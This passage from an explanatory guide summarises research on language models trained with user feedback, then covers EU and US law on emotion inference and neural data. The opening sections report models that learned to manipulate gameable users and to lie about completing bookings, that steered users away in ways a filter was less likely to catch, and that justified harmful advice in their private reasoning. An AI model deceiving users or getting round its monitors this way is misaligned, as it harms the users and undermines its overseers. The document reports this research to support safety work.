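- They mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harm, but it improved scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, using several versions of the instructions. This often helped, and no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about success but taught it to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to notice.

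They also gave the trained model a private space to reason before answering. There it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading its reasoning wouldn't have been a reliable test either.

Versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, but no real person took part in any of these experiments. The researchers call some of the set-ups unrealistic, particularly the one in which users who took the harmful advice always enjoyed the result. They also say paid labellers have an advantage, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it and so can't adapt its manipulation to her.

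### Later tests and larger models

Results from a small policy in step 5 may not hold for a large one. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the simulations and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest.

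Larger models exploited gameable users less when acting as a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more when giving advice as a general assistant (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). The role explained part of this reversal, since describing the assistant as a therapist removed the positive correlation in the advice conversations. The other part was how the model could recognise gameable users. Larger models were more careful when a note described the user as vulnerable, but better at detecting and exploiting a need for approval that showed in the user's writing style.

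Safety training offered some protection, since two models without it became about as exploitative in the therapist role as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues think their training method also helped. It compared five replies to the same prompt, so the model could learn only from replies it was fairly likely to write. Williams and colleagues had picked the best and worst of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to enter the training data.

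Neither existing safety tests nor the models' first replies predicted the damage well. Of seven public tests, only the one for sycophancy strongly predicted harm in the advice conversations, and it failed for the therapist role. In that role, three Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters at first behaved the same with both kinds of user, but one became more exploitative than the other two. A developer therefore has to train policies of several sizes, with the same instructions and user information as the real product.

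These models were no newer than those in the 2024 study, and the feedback again came from a language model. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the training experiment on a current frontier model or with real users. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six frontier models but did not train them on feedback. Across 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiation to work with software tools, a model's rank for manipulation in one setting barely predicted its rank in another (an average correlation of 0.055). Step 6 therefore requires testing the model in the setting where people will use it.

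Such tests should also include people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers recorded how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions changed. Some of the decisions had real stakes. A developer who measured only changes in belief would miss failed attempts at manipulation, which might succeed with other users.

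### Consent and legal limits

For voices, faces and brain signals, the law may rule out a channel before step 1. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* lists satisfaction and amusement among the emotions covered, so the invented measure of how pleased someone sounds would count as inferring an emotion.

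The ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, so it still allows developers to learn from users' follow-up messages. But the law firm Freshfields lists typing patterns as biometric data, along with facial expressions and posture, so an office assistant that inferred frustration from how someone types could be illegal.

Whether the Act allows a system to infer emotions depends as much on where it is used as on the signal. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives the example of a call centre, which may not track its employees' emotions by voice but may track its customers'. The travel company could therefore analyse the voices of holidaymakers, but not those of employees booking business trips. The Act would still class its system as high-risk. The European Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, interpret "workplace" broadly to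 include virtual spaces and job applications. Paid labellers are also at work, so a developer who filmed them to infer their reactions to replies would probably break the rule.

The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but they are narrow under the guidelines. They don't cover general stress monitoring, and developers can't reuse data collected under them to train a chatbot. It is less clear whether the ban covers a product that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as meeting transcription software.

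The United States has no federal law specifically on neural data, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws*, and the health privacy law HIPAA applies only in medical settings. Five states have their own laws: Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut and, since this year, Vermont. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but it was still unsigned when Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* appeared.

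These laws define neural data differently. Connecticut's covers measurements of the central nervous system (Collins, 2026, *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*). California's also covers the peripheral nerves but excludes anything inferred from non-neural sources, according to *Emerging U.S. Regulation of Neural Data*, by the compliance firm Captain Compliance. An EEG headset would fall under both laws, a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm probably only under California's, and a webcam used to infer someone's mood under neither.

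Montana has the most detailed rules on consent. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) reports that a company there must get express consent to collect neural data, use it for research or share it, often separately for each purpose and each recipient. Someone who agrees to wear a headset so that an assistant can adapt to her hasn't necessarily agreed to let the company train a model on her recordings.

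Consent also limits what a company can learn from a channel. The Lisbon user may have agreed to voice analysis, but her mother, talking in the background, has not. If only 15% of users agree, the company can't check whether tone means the same thing for the other 85%, although the policy will serve them too. The company can test the policy on them only with feedback they are willing to give, such as a rating.
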